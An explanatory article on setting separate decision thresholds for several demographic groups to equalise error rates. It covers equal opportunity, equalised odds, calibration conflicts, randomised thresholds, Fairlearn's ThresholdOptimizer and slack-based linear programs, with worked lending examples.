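# Separate decision thresholds for many groups: equalising error rates and the risk of overfitting

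## Why would different groups get different thresholds?

Banks, employers, hospitals and online platforms often use a statistical model to help them make decisions about people. The model gives each person a score, which is higher when a particular outcome, such as a borrower repaying a loan, is more likely. The organisation then picks a threshold and says yes to people who score above it and no to people who score below it. Usually the threshold is the same for everyone.

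Group-specific thresholds change only that last step. The model stays the same, but each group gets its own cutoff, where a group is the people who share one value of a protected attribute such as race, sex or age band. People do this because a single cutoff can produce far more mistakes, or a different kind of mistake, in one group than in another.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), the standard reference, uses a lending example with 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, grouped by race as Asian, white, Hispanic or black. Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for a prime-rate loan. At that cutoff, black people who went on to pay their debts were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who did the same.

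### One lender, four groups

A smaller example with invented numbers shows where such differences come from. A lender has records on 3,200 past applicants in groups A, B, C and D, and knows who repaid. The score takes only four values. Each cell gives the number who repaid out of all applicants with that score.

| Score | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 360 of 400 | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 54 of 60 |
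| 60 | 180 of 300 | 60 of 100 | 300 of 500 | 24 of 40 |
| 40 | 40 of 100 | 120 of 300 | 120 of 300 | 16 of 40 |
| 10 | 20 of 200 | 40 of 400 | no applicants | 6 of 60 |
| All | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 100 of 200 |

The bottom row shows each group's base rate, the share of the group with a positive outcome, which here means repaying. The base rates are 60%, 40%, 60% and 50%. The score is calibrated in every group, meaning that 90% of the people who score 90 repay, 60% of those who score 60 repay, and so on.

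Suppose the lender sets one threshold of 50, so it lends to people who score 60 or 90. In group A, 540 of the 600 people who would repay get a loan, so the true positive rate (TPR) is 90%. Of the 400 who would not repay, 160 also get a loan, so the false positive rate (FPR) is 40%. Moving the threshold changes both rates together. A score's ROC curve is the line through the (FPR, TPR) pairs for all thresholds, and each group has its own curve.

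| The lender lends to | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) | Group C (FPR, TPR) | Group D (FPR, TPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 only | 10%, 60% | 3%, 45% | 5%, 30% | 6%, 54% |
| 60 and above | 40%, 90% | 10%, 60% | 55%, 80% | 22%, 78% |
| 40 and above | 55%, 97% | 40%, 90% | 100%, 100% | 46%, 94% |

The middle row shows the shared threshold. A person in group B who would repay has a 40% chance of refusal, compared with 10% in group A. The gap, the largest difference in a rate between any two groups, is 30 points for the TPR (A against B) and 45 points for the FPR (C against B).

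### Two causes

Groups A and B differ only in how their scores are spread. A given score means the same thing in both, but more of group B sits at 40 and 10, so more of its good borrowers fall below the threshold. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that this happens under a single threshold even when every score is perfectly accurate. Its main case is COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. A "positive" there is the bad outcome, so a false positive is someone wrongly rated dangerous. In Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted a risk model to these data and found that it ranked defendants about equally well in both groups. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen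 non-reoffender, was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. The false positive rate was still much higher for black defendants. A gap in error rates alone is therefore weak evidence that a score is worse for one group.

The model is sometimes less accurate for one group, as it is for group C. Group C has the same base rate as group A, but half its applicants score 60 and nobody scores 10, because the model has too little information to separate good borrowers from bad. At the shared threshold, the lender refuses more good borrowers and approves more bad ones in group C than in group A.

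Real lending data provide good evidence of this second cause. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, matched US credit files with mortgage and demographic records. Lenders never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether rejected mortgage applicants kept up with their other debts. Measured by AUC, credit scores predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income applicants. Training a separate model for each group barely helped. Differences in the credit files, such as fewer loans or a shorter history, explained about half of the shortfall. In the credit data used by Hardt and colleagues, the score was also most accurate for white people, the largest group.

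The two causes need different remedies. In the table, lending to group B at 40 and above gives the same rates as lending to group A at 60 and above, an FPR of 40% and a TPR of 90%, so separate thresholds remove the gap between them. No threshold gives group C those rates, because its ROC curve runs below that point. Only better information about group C's members could raise the curve.

### Three conditions a lender might aim for

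Demographic parity requires every group to get positive decisions at the same rate. At the shared threshold, the lender approves 70% of group A, 30% of B, 70% of C and 50% of D. To approve 70% of every group, it would have to lower group D's cutoff to 40. Even a cutoff of 40 would approve too few people in group B, so the lender would also have to approve 100 people there who score 10, nine in ten of whom will default. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which would approve 60% of group A and 40% of B. The lender could also satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another.

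Equal opportunity requires every group to have the same TPR, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. With a target of 90%, the lender keeps the cutoff of 60 for group A and lowers it to 40 for group B. Groups C and D need something in between. In both, the lender approves everyone who scores 60 or above, plus a random half of the people who score 40 in group C and a random three quarters of them in group D. This randomised threshold is needed because the score has only four values. With a finely graded score, one fixed cutoff per group would be enough. Equal opportunity doesn't limit false positives, and group C's FPR rises to 78%.

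Equalised odds is stricter, since both the TPR and the FPR must match. Groups A, B and D can all reach an FPR of 40% and a TPR of 90%, group D by the same lottery as before. Group C cannot, so the lender must move the other three down to a point that group C can reach, such as an FPR of 55% and a TPR of 80%. It would then refuse some people in group A it knows are good risks and approve others it knows are bad ones. In general, the highest TPR the lender can give every group at a given FPR is the one the score achieves in its worst group. Hardt and colleagues see this partly as a merit, because the lender bears the cost of poor prediction and is in a position to collect better data.

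### Two things called calibration

A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, 60% of the people who score 60 turn out positive, and likewise for every other score. All four columns of the example are calibrated in this way. Recalibrating means adjusting the scores, often separately for each group, until they are calibrated. Choosing a threshold means setting the cutoff for a decision without changing the scores.

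The word "calibration" is also used for setting thresholds. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026), for instance, puts group-specific thresholds under the heading "Output Calibration", and the labelled records people use to choose thresholds are commonly called calibration data. Here, "calibrated" refers only to what a score means, not to the thresholds the lender chooses.

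A lender may need to recalibrate its scores, set separate thresholds to equalise error rates, or both. COMPAS scores ignore gender, and Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. A single cutoff on such a scale in effect sets a different risk threshold for each group, as *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) shows in general terms. Recalibrating the scores fixes this problem, but groups A and B in the example need no recalibration and still have very different error rates. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) attributes this difference to turning scores into yes-or-no decisions, which discards different information in each group and so makes group membership matter again.

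Adding 20 points to every score in group B and keeping the cutoff at 50 would also close the gap, because the decisions would be the same as with a cutoff of 30. But the scores would then be wrong, because only 40% of the people in group B with an adjusted score of 60 would repay.

### Why the conditions conflict

This is an instance of a general result. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score calibrated within each group cannot also have equal averages across groups for both the truly positive and the truly negative, unless the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

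A few lines of algebra show why. Write scores as probabilities, and take a group with base rate *p* in which the truly positive average *u* and the truly negative average *v*. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to *p*, so

*pu* + (1 − *p*)*v* = *p*, which rearranges to *v* / (1 − *u*) = *p* / (1 − *p*).

If two groups share *u* and *v*, the left-hand side is the same for both, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *u* = 1 and *v* = 0. In the example, repayers average 0.75 in group A and 0.625 in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that approximate versions of the conditions conflict in the same way, so allowing a small tolerance does not remove the conflict.

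Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a companion result about decisions. Let precision be the share of positive decisions that turn out right. Then

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR.

When base rates differ, two groups with equal precision cannot also have equal TPRs and equal FPRs. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, if precision and TPR were equal for both groups, the FPR would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

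The conflict arises only when a single score, or a single set of decisions, has to meet both demands. With cutoffs of 60 for group A and 40 for group B, the lender keeps calibrated scores and gets equalised odds, but precision differs, with 77% of loans repaid in group A and 60% in group B. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, build calibrated scores that produce equal error rates at one shared cutoff. This works only if the data are informative enough, and precision still differs between groups.

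### Why adjust the decisions and not the model

Changing thresholds is a form of post-processing, which means altering a finished model's decisions without retraining it. The alternatives are to change the training data, for example by reweighting it, or to build the fairness condition into the training. Post-processing has drawn the least research of the three. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review that counted 56 publications on post-processing, 123 on changing the data and 212 on changing the training.

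Separate thresholds are practical because choosing them requires only the scores, true outcomes and group of each person in a set of past records. The model can be a simple formula or a neural network, and its owner doesn't have to reveal how it works. This suits a hospital or school that buys its scores from a vendor, or an organisation that discovers a problem after the system is running, which is the use that the Alan Turing Institute's *Threshold Optimiser* page singles out. Hardt and colleagues point out that aggregate counts like those in the first table are enough, so nobody has to hand over raw personal data.

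They also recommend it only when better features and more data are no longer an option. The decision-maker must know each new applicant's group to apply the right cutoff, which may breach US and EU discrimination law, according to the documentation of Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit.

### More than two groups

Much of this literature considers only two groups. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, surveyed the common fairness measures and found that the usual definitions of demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds all assume an attribute with two values. Chouldechova's COMPAS data contained six racial groups, and she analysed the largest two.

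Every group has to match every other, so two groups have one difference to close, four groups have six, and six groups have fifteen. The usual measure of failure is the gap defined above, the largest difference between any two groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) and *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) both use it. People often accept a gap within a stated tolerance of a few points, called the slack, instead of requiring exact equality.

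Bian and You warn that merging groups until two remain can hide discrimination. In the example, if B, C and D are merged and compared with group A at the shared threshold, the merged group has a TPR of 72.5% and an FPR of 27.5%. The FPR gap shrinks from 45 points to 12.5 because group C's many false positives offset group B's few.

The number of groups grows even faster when attributes are combined. Race and gender with two values each make four intersectional groups, and some combinations will have very few members, which makes their error rates hard to measure. Some methods only work with two groups. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested fixes for early warning systems that outside vendors control, and had to drop one called xOrder because its algorithm takes exactly two groups as input, while the data had four age categories and three gender categories.

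## How are thresholds chosen that give several groups the same error rates?

Hardt and colleagues worked out an exact method that, unlike xOrder, works for any number of groups. It needs only each group's ROC curve and base rate. It also handles intersectional groups, because a lender can treat each combination of attributes as one value of a single attribute. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes this step but warns that it is only formal and does not capture the particular disadvantages that people in two protected categories may face.

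The lender also has to put a price on its mistakes. Equal error rates alone are easy to get, because refusing everyone gives every group a TPR and an FPR of zero. So the lender sets a cost for each false positive (a loan that goes bad) and each false negative (a good borrower refused), and looks for the cheapest rule that meets the fairness condition. Without any such condition, and with calibrated scores, the cheapest rule is to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above

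cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

The cutoff is 50% when both mistakes cost the same. Hardt and colleagues assumed that a false positive costs their lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a false negative, which puts the cutoff at 82%.

### Equal opportunity

Equal opportunity concerns only people who are truly positive, so each group's threshold depends only on the scores of its own truly positive members. Suppose the lender wants a TPR of 80%. It sets group A's threshold at the 20th percentile of the scores of the people in that group who repaid, so that 80% of them score above it. It does the same for every other group. In general, for a target TPR of τ, each group's threshold is the (1 − τ) quantile of the scores of its truly positive members. Adding a group therefore requires computing only one more percentile.

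The lender still has to choose τ. Each value of τ fixes all the thresholds, and the thresholds fix each group's FPR, so the total cost is a function of τ alone:

cost(τ) = sum over groups of [cost of a false positive × number of negatives × FPR at τ + cost of a false negative × number of positives × (1 − τ)].

As τ goes up, the second term falls in a straight line. The first term rises faster and faster, because an ROC curve normally flattens towards the right, so accepting each extra good borrower means accepting more bad ones than the last. The sum therefore has a single lowest point. Hardt and colleagues find it by ternary search, which compares the sum at two values of τ, discards the third of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats. Twenty rounds narrow the range to about 0.03% of its original width.

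When scores come in steps, as in the lending example, there may be no cutoff that hits τ exactly, in which case the lender has to randomise. The Fairlearn documentation gives an example of this with a model that predicts whether hospital patients with diabetes will be readmitted. For women, the software uses a threshold of 0.110 with probability 63% and 0.096 with probability 37%. A woman who scores above 0.110 always gets a positive prediction, and one who scores between the two values gets it 37% of the time. For men, it uses 0.104 in 99.7% of cases, so their threshold is effectively fixed.

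### Equalised odds

Equalised odds also requires the groups to have the same FPR. A fixed threshold puts a group at one point on its own ROC curve, so fixed thresholds work only if all the curves pass through the same point. Two curves may well cross, but Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) point out in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* that three or more are very unlikely to meet at one point, except at the two ends, where the lender refuses everyone or approves everyone. Even where the curves do cross, the thresholds for that point may lead to poor lending decisions.

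Randomised thresholds get round this. Suppose the lender uses a low threshold with probability *p* and a high one with probability 1 − *p*. The group's FPR is then the weighted average of the two FPRs, and its TPR is the weighted average of the two TPRs. On the ROC graph, the group sits on the straight line between the two points, and changing *p* slides it along that line. The rule for an individual has three parts:

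- below the low threshold, refuse;
- between the two thresholds, approve with probability *p*;
- above the high threshold, approve.

In the lending example, the lender had to bring the other groups down to group C's point, an FPR of 55% and a TPR of 80%. Group A reaches that point if the lender approves everyone who scores 90 and a random half of everyone else. This approves 480 of the 600 repayers and 220 of the 400 defaulters. Group B reaches it if the lender approves everyone who scores 60 or above and a random half of the rest.

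Randomising can also help with other fairness conditions. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a small example in which the only fixed rules that satisfy demographic parity are approving everyone and approving no one. Both have an error rate of one half. A randomised rule that satisfies demographic parity has an error rate of three eighths.

Together, the mixtures fill a region of the graph. Its lower edge is the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which the lender reaches by ignoring the score and approving people at random. Its upper edge is the ROC curve, with straight lines bridging any dents (the convex hull of the curve). Two thresholds are always enough to reach a point inside the region. A line through the point, parallel to the diagonal, meets the upper edge on both sides of it, and those two places give the thresholds to mix.

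With a region for each group, the solution takes three more steps.

1. Overlay the regions and keep the part they all share. Every point in it is an FPR and a TPR that all groups can have at once.
2. Find the cheapest point in the shared part. It always lies on the upper edge, since moving up from any other point gains good borrowers at no cost.
3. For each group, find the thresholds and the probability that produce that point. A group whose own curve passes through it needs only one threshold.

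The cost in the second step is

cost of a false positive × share of negatives × FPR + cost of a false negative × share of positives × (1 − TPR).

Hardt and colleagues leave the shares of positives and negatives out of their printed formula. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) includes them, which matters a good deal when positives are rare. Expected loss is lowest at the point where the gain in TPR from raising FPR further no longer outweighs the added false positives. Ternary search also finds this point.

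### Why the least predictable group sets the limit

At each FPR, the upper edge of the shared region is the lowest of the groups' curves, which is why group C limited the true positive rate the others could reach in the lending example. Different groups can have the lowest curve at different FPRs, because curves can cross.

Adding a group can only lower this edge or leave it unchanged. The group's size makes no difference, so a group with 1% of the applicants limits the others as much as a group with 40% would. The incentive to collect better data, which Hardt and colleagues welcome, therefore applies to small groups too.

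Equal opportunity avoids this limit because it lets false positive rates differ between groups. In the credit data, Hardt and colleagues found that equalised odds cost the lender more than twice as much profit as equal opportunity.

### Three groups worked through

This example uses invented score distributions. In groups E, F and G, the scores of truly negative people are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of truly positive people have the same spread, but their mean is 1 in group E, 1.5 in F and 2 in G. The score separates positive from negative people better when the two distributions are further apart, so the model predicts worst in group E and best in group G.

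| | Group E | Group F | Group G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score of positives | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Threshold for a TPR of 80% | 0.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |
| FPR at that threshold | 43.7% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| TPR if the FPR is 20% | 56.3% | 74.5% | 87.7% |

The thresholds in the second row come from the percentile rule. In a normal distribution, 80% of people score above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so each threshold is the positives' mean minus 0.84. Every group has the same TPR, but a truly negative person in group E is more than three times as likely to get a positive decision as one in group G.

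The last row gives the answer for equalised odds at an FPR of 20%. Group E can reach a TPR of at most 56.3%, so all three groups use that TPR. Group E uses a single threshold of 0.84. The other two need randomised thresholds, and many pairs work. Group F can, for example, refuse everyone below 0, approve everyone above 1.88, and approve those in between with a probability of 36%. Group G can do the same with thresholds of 0 and 2.54 and a probability of 39%.

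If half of each group is truly positive, a person in group G who scores 2.5 has a 95% chance of being positive and one who scores 0.1 has a 14% chance, but both get a positive decision 39% of the time. A person in group E who scores 0.85 has a 59% chance of being positive and always gets a positive decision.

The FPR of 20% was an arbitrary choice. A different aim is to minimise the share of wrong decisions. Suppose also that the groups are equal in size and that both kinds of mistake count equally. With no fairness condition, the best thresholds are 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and 23.1% of decisions are wrong. Under equal opportunity, the lowest error rate is 23.5%, at a TPR of 78%. Under equalised odds, the best point is an FPR of 30.9% and a TPR of 69.1%, which are group E's rates with no fairness condition. The error rate is then 30.9% in all three groups, which is unchanged for group E but up from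 22.7% in group F and 15.9% in group G.

### What the rules look like on real data

Small and colleagues applied the method to the same credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, with scores on a scale from 0 to 100. They found these rules for equalised odds:

| Group | Refuse below | Approve from | Chance of approval in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Black | 23.5 | 85 | 97.2% |
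| Asian | 35.5 | 49 | 72.8% |
| Hispanic | 30 | 30 | none in between |

Hispanic borrowers have the lowest ROC curve at the chosen point, so only they get a fixed cutoff. The rule for black borrowers is close to a fixed cutoff of 23.5, since almost everyone above it gets a loan. For white borrowers, the decision is random over a wide range of scores.

Fairlearn reaches a point below a group's curve slightly differently. It ignores the score for a random share of the group and gives those people a positive decision with a fixed probability, which is the same for every group. In the hospital data, which has six racial categories, that probability is 51.1%. Fairlearn ignores the scores of 44.5% of Asian patients, 31.1% of Hispanic patients, 10.7% of African American patients and 7.1% of white patients. It ignores almost none in the "Other" and "Unknown" categories, so the chosen point lies on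 or very near both of their curves.

By these numbers, an Asian patient gets a positive prediction 78% of the time with a very high score and 23% of the time with a very low one. For a patient in the "Other" category, the figures are 100% and 0%. Fairlearn warns that positive predictions made by chance, regardless of the patient's score, are unacceptable in some uses. It also describes the result as "leveling down", because the groups with higher curves lose accuracy and nobody gains any. Whether that is acceptable is a moral question and, in some settings, a legal one.

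### Different rules, same error rates

Many mixtures produce the same point, so the lender can choose among them on other grounds. Hardt and colleagues pick the pair of thresholds with the fewest people whose scores fall between them.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, look for the rule that changes the fewest of the original decisions. One version of their method starts from a group's ordinary thresholds and replaces a share λ of the decisions with random ones, each positive with probability *q*. If FNR (the false negative rate) stands for 1 − TPR, then

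λ = [(target FPR + target FNR) − (original FPR + original FNR)] / [1 − (original FPR + original FNR)],

*q* = [target FPR − (1 − λ) × original FPR] / λ.

In the illustration, group G's own best threshold is 1, which gives an FPR and an FNR of 15.9% each. The target for both is 30.9%, so the formulas give a λ of 44% and a *q* of 50%. The lender would keep the threshold of 1 but decide 44% of the group's cases by tossing a fair coin, compared with 30% in group F. On US census data with five groups, Jiang and Dobriban's method changed about 3% of decisions, but they allowed gaps of up to 5 points between groups in both error rates and precision.

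Small and colleagues object to giving everyone between two thresholds the same probability of a loan. In their data, a white borrower with a score of 49.5 has the same 50% chance of a loan as one with a score of 25, who is 6.6 times as likely to default. They replace the constant probability with a curve that rises with the score, then search again for the thresholds that equalise the error rates. The borrower with 49.5 becomes 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get the loan as the borrower with 25, depending on the shape of the curve. The remaining gap in error rates is below 0.02 percentage points, and accuracy barely changes. Chance still decides whether some borrowers between the thresholds get a loan.

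### When there are no scores

Some vendors supply only yes-or-no decisions. Each group then has a single point on the ROC graph, and its region has four corners: refusing everyone, following the decisions, reversing all of them, and approving everyone. For each group, the lender chooses the probability of approving a person the model approved and the probability of approving a person it refused. Hardt and colleagues show that finding the choice with the lowest expected loss is a linear program (minimising a linear function under linear constraints), which standard software solves quickly.

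The four-cornered region is smaller than the one a score provides, so equalising the error rates usually reduces performance more. Jiang and Dobriban similarly point out that if a method fixes the thresholds before choosing whose decisions to randomise, the best point may lie outside what those thresholds allow.

### How good is the result?

Among rules that satisfy equalised odds and use only the score and the group, the method finds the one with the lowest expected loss. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with an ideal score, no other rule that satisfies equalised odds has a lower expected loss, even if it uses all the original data. An ideal score equals the true probability of a positive outcome given everything the lender knows about a person, including their group.

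Real scores fall short of this, but the theorem extends to them. If the loss from a mistake is at most 1, using the real score adds a loss of at most 2√2 × *d*. Here *d* is the largest difference, at any threshold, between the shares of people above it under the real and ideal scores, measured separately for positives and negatives in each group. A lender with a good score therefore has little to gain from retraining its model to satisfy equalised odds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a lender with a poor score.

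Both results are for known ROC curves. Hardt and colleagues say they ignore sampling error because a few rates per group are easy to estimate when the groups are reasonably balanced. But a lender has to estimate the curves from calibration data, and when there are many groups, some will be small.

### Allowing some slack

If the lender lets error rates differ somewhat between groups, the groups no longer have to share one point. Cruz and Hardt, who needed to solve this looser problem to compare 11,000 models, write it as a linear program.

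The variables are an FPR and a TPR for each group, so six groups need twelve variables. There are two kinds of constraint:

- Each group's point must lie inside its own region, the convex hull of its ROC curve. The hull's upper edge consists of straight segments when the curve comes from data, so this is a set of linear inequalities.
- For every pair of groups, the FPRs may differ by at most the slack *r*, and so may the TPRs.

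The program minimises the same objective as before. The overall FPR is now the average of the groups' FPRs, weighted by each group's share of all negatives, and the overall TPR is the average of their TPRs, weighted by each group's share of all positives. When *r* = 0, all groups must have the same FPR and TPR, and the problem reduces to the exact method.

Limiting the gaps between six groups on two error rates takes 60 inequalities, because there are 15 pairs of groups and each rate can differ in either direction. Jiang and Dobriban reduce this to 24 by adding two variables, a central value for each rate, and requiring every group's rate to be within *r*/2 of the centre. This is possible exactly when no two groups' rates differ by more than *r*.

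Slack can also make randomising unnecessary. At *r* = 0, every group with a higher curve has to sit inside its region, which only a randomised threshold can achieve. Slack lets each group move towards the point the lender would choose for that group alone. If the curves are close enough together, all the groups reach the upper edges of their regions. A fixed threshold is enough at a corner of the edge, and between two corners the lender needs at most a random choice between neighbouring thresholds. In the example that Cruz and Hardt plot, a slack of 0.05 is enough for this.

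Groups E, F and G are further apart. Under the same assumptions about size, base rates and costs, the program gives:

| Slack | Wrong decisions | Groups with randomised thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% | F and G |
| 5 points | 27.5% | F and G |
| 10 points | 24.8% | G |
| 15 points | 23.1% | none |

Group E keeps the same threshold at every level of slack, with 30.9% of its decisions wrong. Only groups F and G benefit, because their FPR can be lower and their TPR higher than group E's by the amount of the slack. At 15 points of slack, all three groups have the thresholds they would have with no fairness condition, so the condition has no effect. Even a slack that looks modest can therefore allow most of the gap that the lender set out to close.

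Cruz and Hardt published their program as the Python package error-parity. According to its *Overview*, the package computes the convex hulls, solves for the best points under the chosen slack, and uses randomised thresholds where a point falls inside a group's hull. Fairlearn's tool, by contrast, aims for exact equality.

A lender that wants to avoid any randomness in its decisions can use only fixed thresholds. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) describes this approach for intersectional groups. The tolerated gap defines a band around each group's ROC curve, and the other groups' points must lie within it. Real data give only a limited number of points on each curve, so the lender can try every combination and keep the best one that meets this condition.

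## How do grid searches and iterative methods cope with many groups?

If the lender considers 100 candidate fixed thresholds for each of two groups, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. Each further group multiplies the number by 100, so five groups have 10¹⁰ combinations and six have 10¹². At a million combinations a second, the search takes about three hours for five groups and eleven and a half days for six. Sixty groups have 10¹²⁰ combinations, which no computer could check.

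Lenders rarely need this joint search. Under the usual fairness conditions, the groups affect each other only through the rate they have to share, so the lender can set that rate first and then choose each group's threshold separately.

### Fixing the shared rate first

Under equal opportunity, each group's threshold depends only on the target TPR and the group's own records. The lender can therefore add up the groups' costs at each target in a list and keep the target with the lowest total.

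A list of 1,000 targets takes 1,000 steps per group, so five groups take 5,000 steps, compared with 10¹⁰ combinations in the joint search. Sixty groups take 60,000 steps.

The table does this for the four groups in the first lending example, weighting both kinds of mistake equally. Each of the four middle columns gives the number of defaulters in one group who get a loan, and the lender can fill in each column without looking at the other groups.

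| Target TPR | A | B | C | D | Good borrowers refused, all groups | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 60 | 140 | 10 | 680 | 930 |
| 70% | 80 | 120 | 180 | 17 | 510 | 907 |
| 80% | 120 | 180 | 220 | 25 | 340 | 885 |
| 90% | 160 | 240 | 310 | 40 | 170 | 920 |

The best target is 80%, and a finer list of targets gives the same answer. With that target, the lender uses a fixed cutoff of 60 for group C. In group A, it approves everyone who scores 90 and a random two thirds of those who score 60. In groups B and D, it approves everyone who scores 60 or above, plus two thirds of those who score 40 in group B and one eighth of those in group D. Of the 3,200 decisions, 885 are wrong, compared with 824 when everyone faces a cutoff of 50.

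The ternary search that Hardt and colleagues use needs far fewer steps than a grid search over 1,000 targets, but it works only if the total loss curve has a single dip. A grid search also suits objectives with several dips.

Other conditions can be split by group in the same way. For demographic parity, the shared rate is the proportion of people approved, and each group's threshold is a percentile of all its scores. For equalised odds, the lender goes through a list of FPRs and, at each one, compares the groups only to find their lowest TPR.

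### How ThresholdOptimizer works

Fairlearn's tool for setting thresholds, ThresholdOptimizer, is a grid search of this kind. It works in five steps:

1. For each group, it lists every threshold that makes a difference. A group with *m* different scores has *m* + 1 of them: one between each pair of neighbouring scores, one below all the scores and one above them all.
2. It computes the group's rates at each threshold and joins the results into a curve, leaving out any points that fall in a dent.
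3. It reads each group's curve at evenly spaced values of the shared rate between 0 and 1. By default there are 1,000 values, about 0.1 percentage points apart.
4. At each value, it combines the groups' results on the chosen objective, weighted by group size, and keeps the value with the best total.
5. For each group, it stores the two thresholds on either side of the chosen point and the probability of using each.

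The last step interpolates between two thresholds to produce a randomised one. If the chosen TPR is 80% and a group's nearest thresholds give 78% and 83%, the tool uses the 83% threshold 40% of the time. Every group therefore reaches the chosen rate exactly on the calibration data, however coarse the grid is. The only effect of a coarse grid is that the chosen rate may be slightly worse than the best one.

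The default grid is too coarse for a system that must make very few false positives. Its lowest value above zero is a false positive rate of 0.1%, at which a platform that checks a million harmless posts a day would wrongly remove 1,000 of them. The platform can set a larger grid, but computation grows in proportion to its size.

Users can equalise the share of positive decisions, the TPR, the FPR, the false negative rate or the true negative rate (1 − FPR), or they can choose equalised odds. The tool then maximises accuracy or balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and the true negative rate. Users who equalise a single rate can also choose from a few other objectives. The tool does not offer equal precision.

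A setting that is off by default also lets the tool approve people below a threshold instead of above it. Fairlearn advises users to investigate any group where this happens, because it means higher scores don't go with more positive outcomes in that group. In a very small group, this can happen by chance.

### How slack changes the search

ThresholdOptimizer allows no gap between the groups' rates. If the lender tolerates a gap, the groups no longer share one rate, and it may seem necessary to compare every pair of groups. *K* groups make *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of *K*.

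The reformulation that Jiang and Dobriban used for six groups avoids this growth by keeping every rate within *r*/2 of a common centre. Xian and Zhao (2024) use it for any number of groups in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*. It is equivalent to the original limit of *r* between any two rates. If no two rates differ by more than *r*, all of them are within *r*/2 of the midpoint between the highest and the lowest, and any two rates within *r*/2 of the same centre differ by at most *r*.

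For equalised odds, which needs a centre for each of its two rates, the number of inequalities is:

| Groups | Pairs | Inequalities, comparing every pair | Inequalities, with common centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 15 | 60 | 24 |
| 12 | 66 | 264 | 48 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 7,080 | 240 |

Fixing the centre also lets the lender treat the groups separately again, because it can choose the best rate for each group within *r*/2 of the centre. In the lending example, the best TPRs for groups A, B, C and D, taken separately, are 90%, 60%, 80% and 78%. With 15 points of slack and a centre of 77.5%, every group must have a TPR between 70% and 85%. Group A's TPR falls to 85%, group B's rises to 70%, and the other two stay the same. The lender then makes 854 wrong decisions, about halfway between the 885 under exact equality and the 824 with no condition. A grid of 1,000 centres takes 1,000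 steps per group, the same as before.

Equalised odds with slack is slower to search this way, because two centres with 1,000 values each give a million combinations to check for every group. The linear program from the previous section solves that problem directly, so the grid is unnecessary.

Xian and Zhao use the centres in a linear program for a wider range of problems. Their method, LinearPost, handles outcomes with more than two values, several fairness conditions at once, and people who belong to more than one group. It gives each group a weight for each possible decision. For each person, it adds the weights for their groups to the expected cost of each decision and picks the decision with the lowest total. If the lender doesn't know someone's group, the method uses estimated probabilities of membership.

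### Two groups and a binary search

Some methods don't go through a list of shared rates. They start from one set of thresholds and improve it in steps.

The simplest of them is a binary search for two groups, which Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, take from an earlier method called FairBayes. It applies to demographic parity and not to error rates. Scores are estimated probabilities and both mistakes cost the same, so without a fairness condition both cutoffs would be 50%. To reduce the gap, the method moves the two cutoffs in opposite directions, and a single number *t* controls both:

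cutoff for group 1 = 1/2 + *t* / (2 × group 1's share of all people),

cutoff for group 2 = 1/2 − *t* / (2 × group 2's share of all people).

If group 1 has 80% of the people and *t* is 0.04, the cutoffs are 52.5% for group 1 and 40% for group 2. The smaller group's cutoff moves further because changing its approval rate by one point affects fewer decisions.

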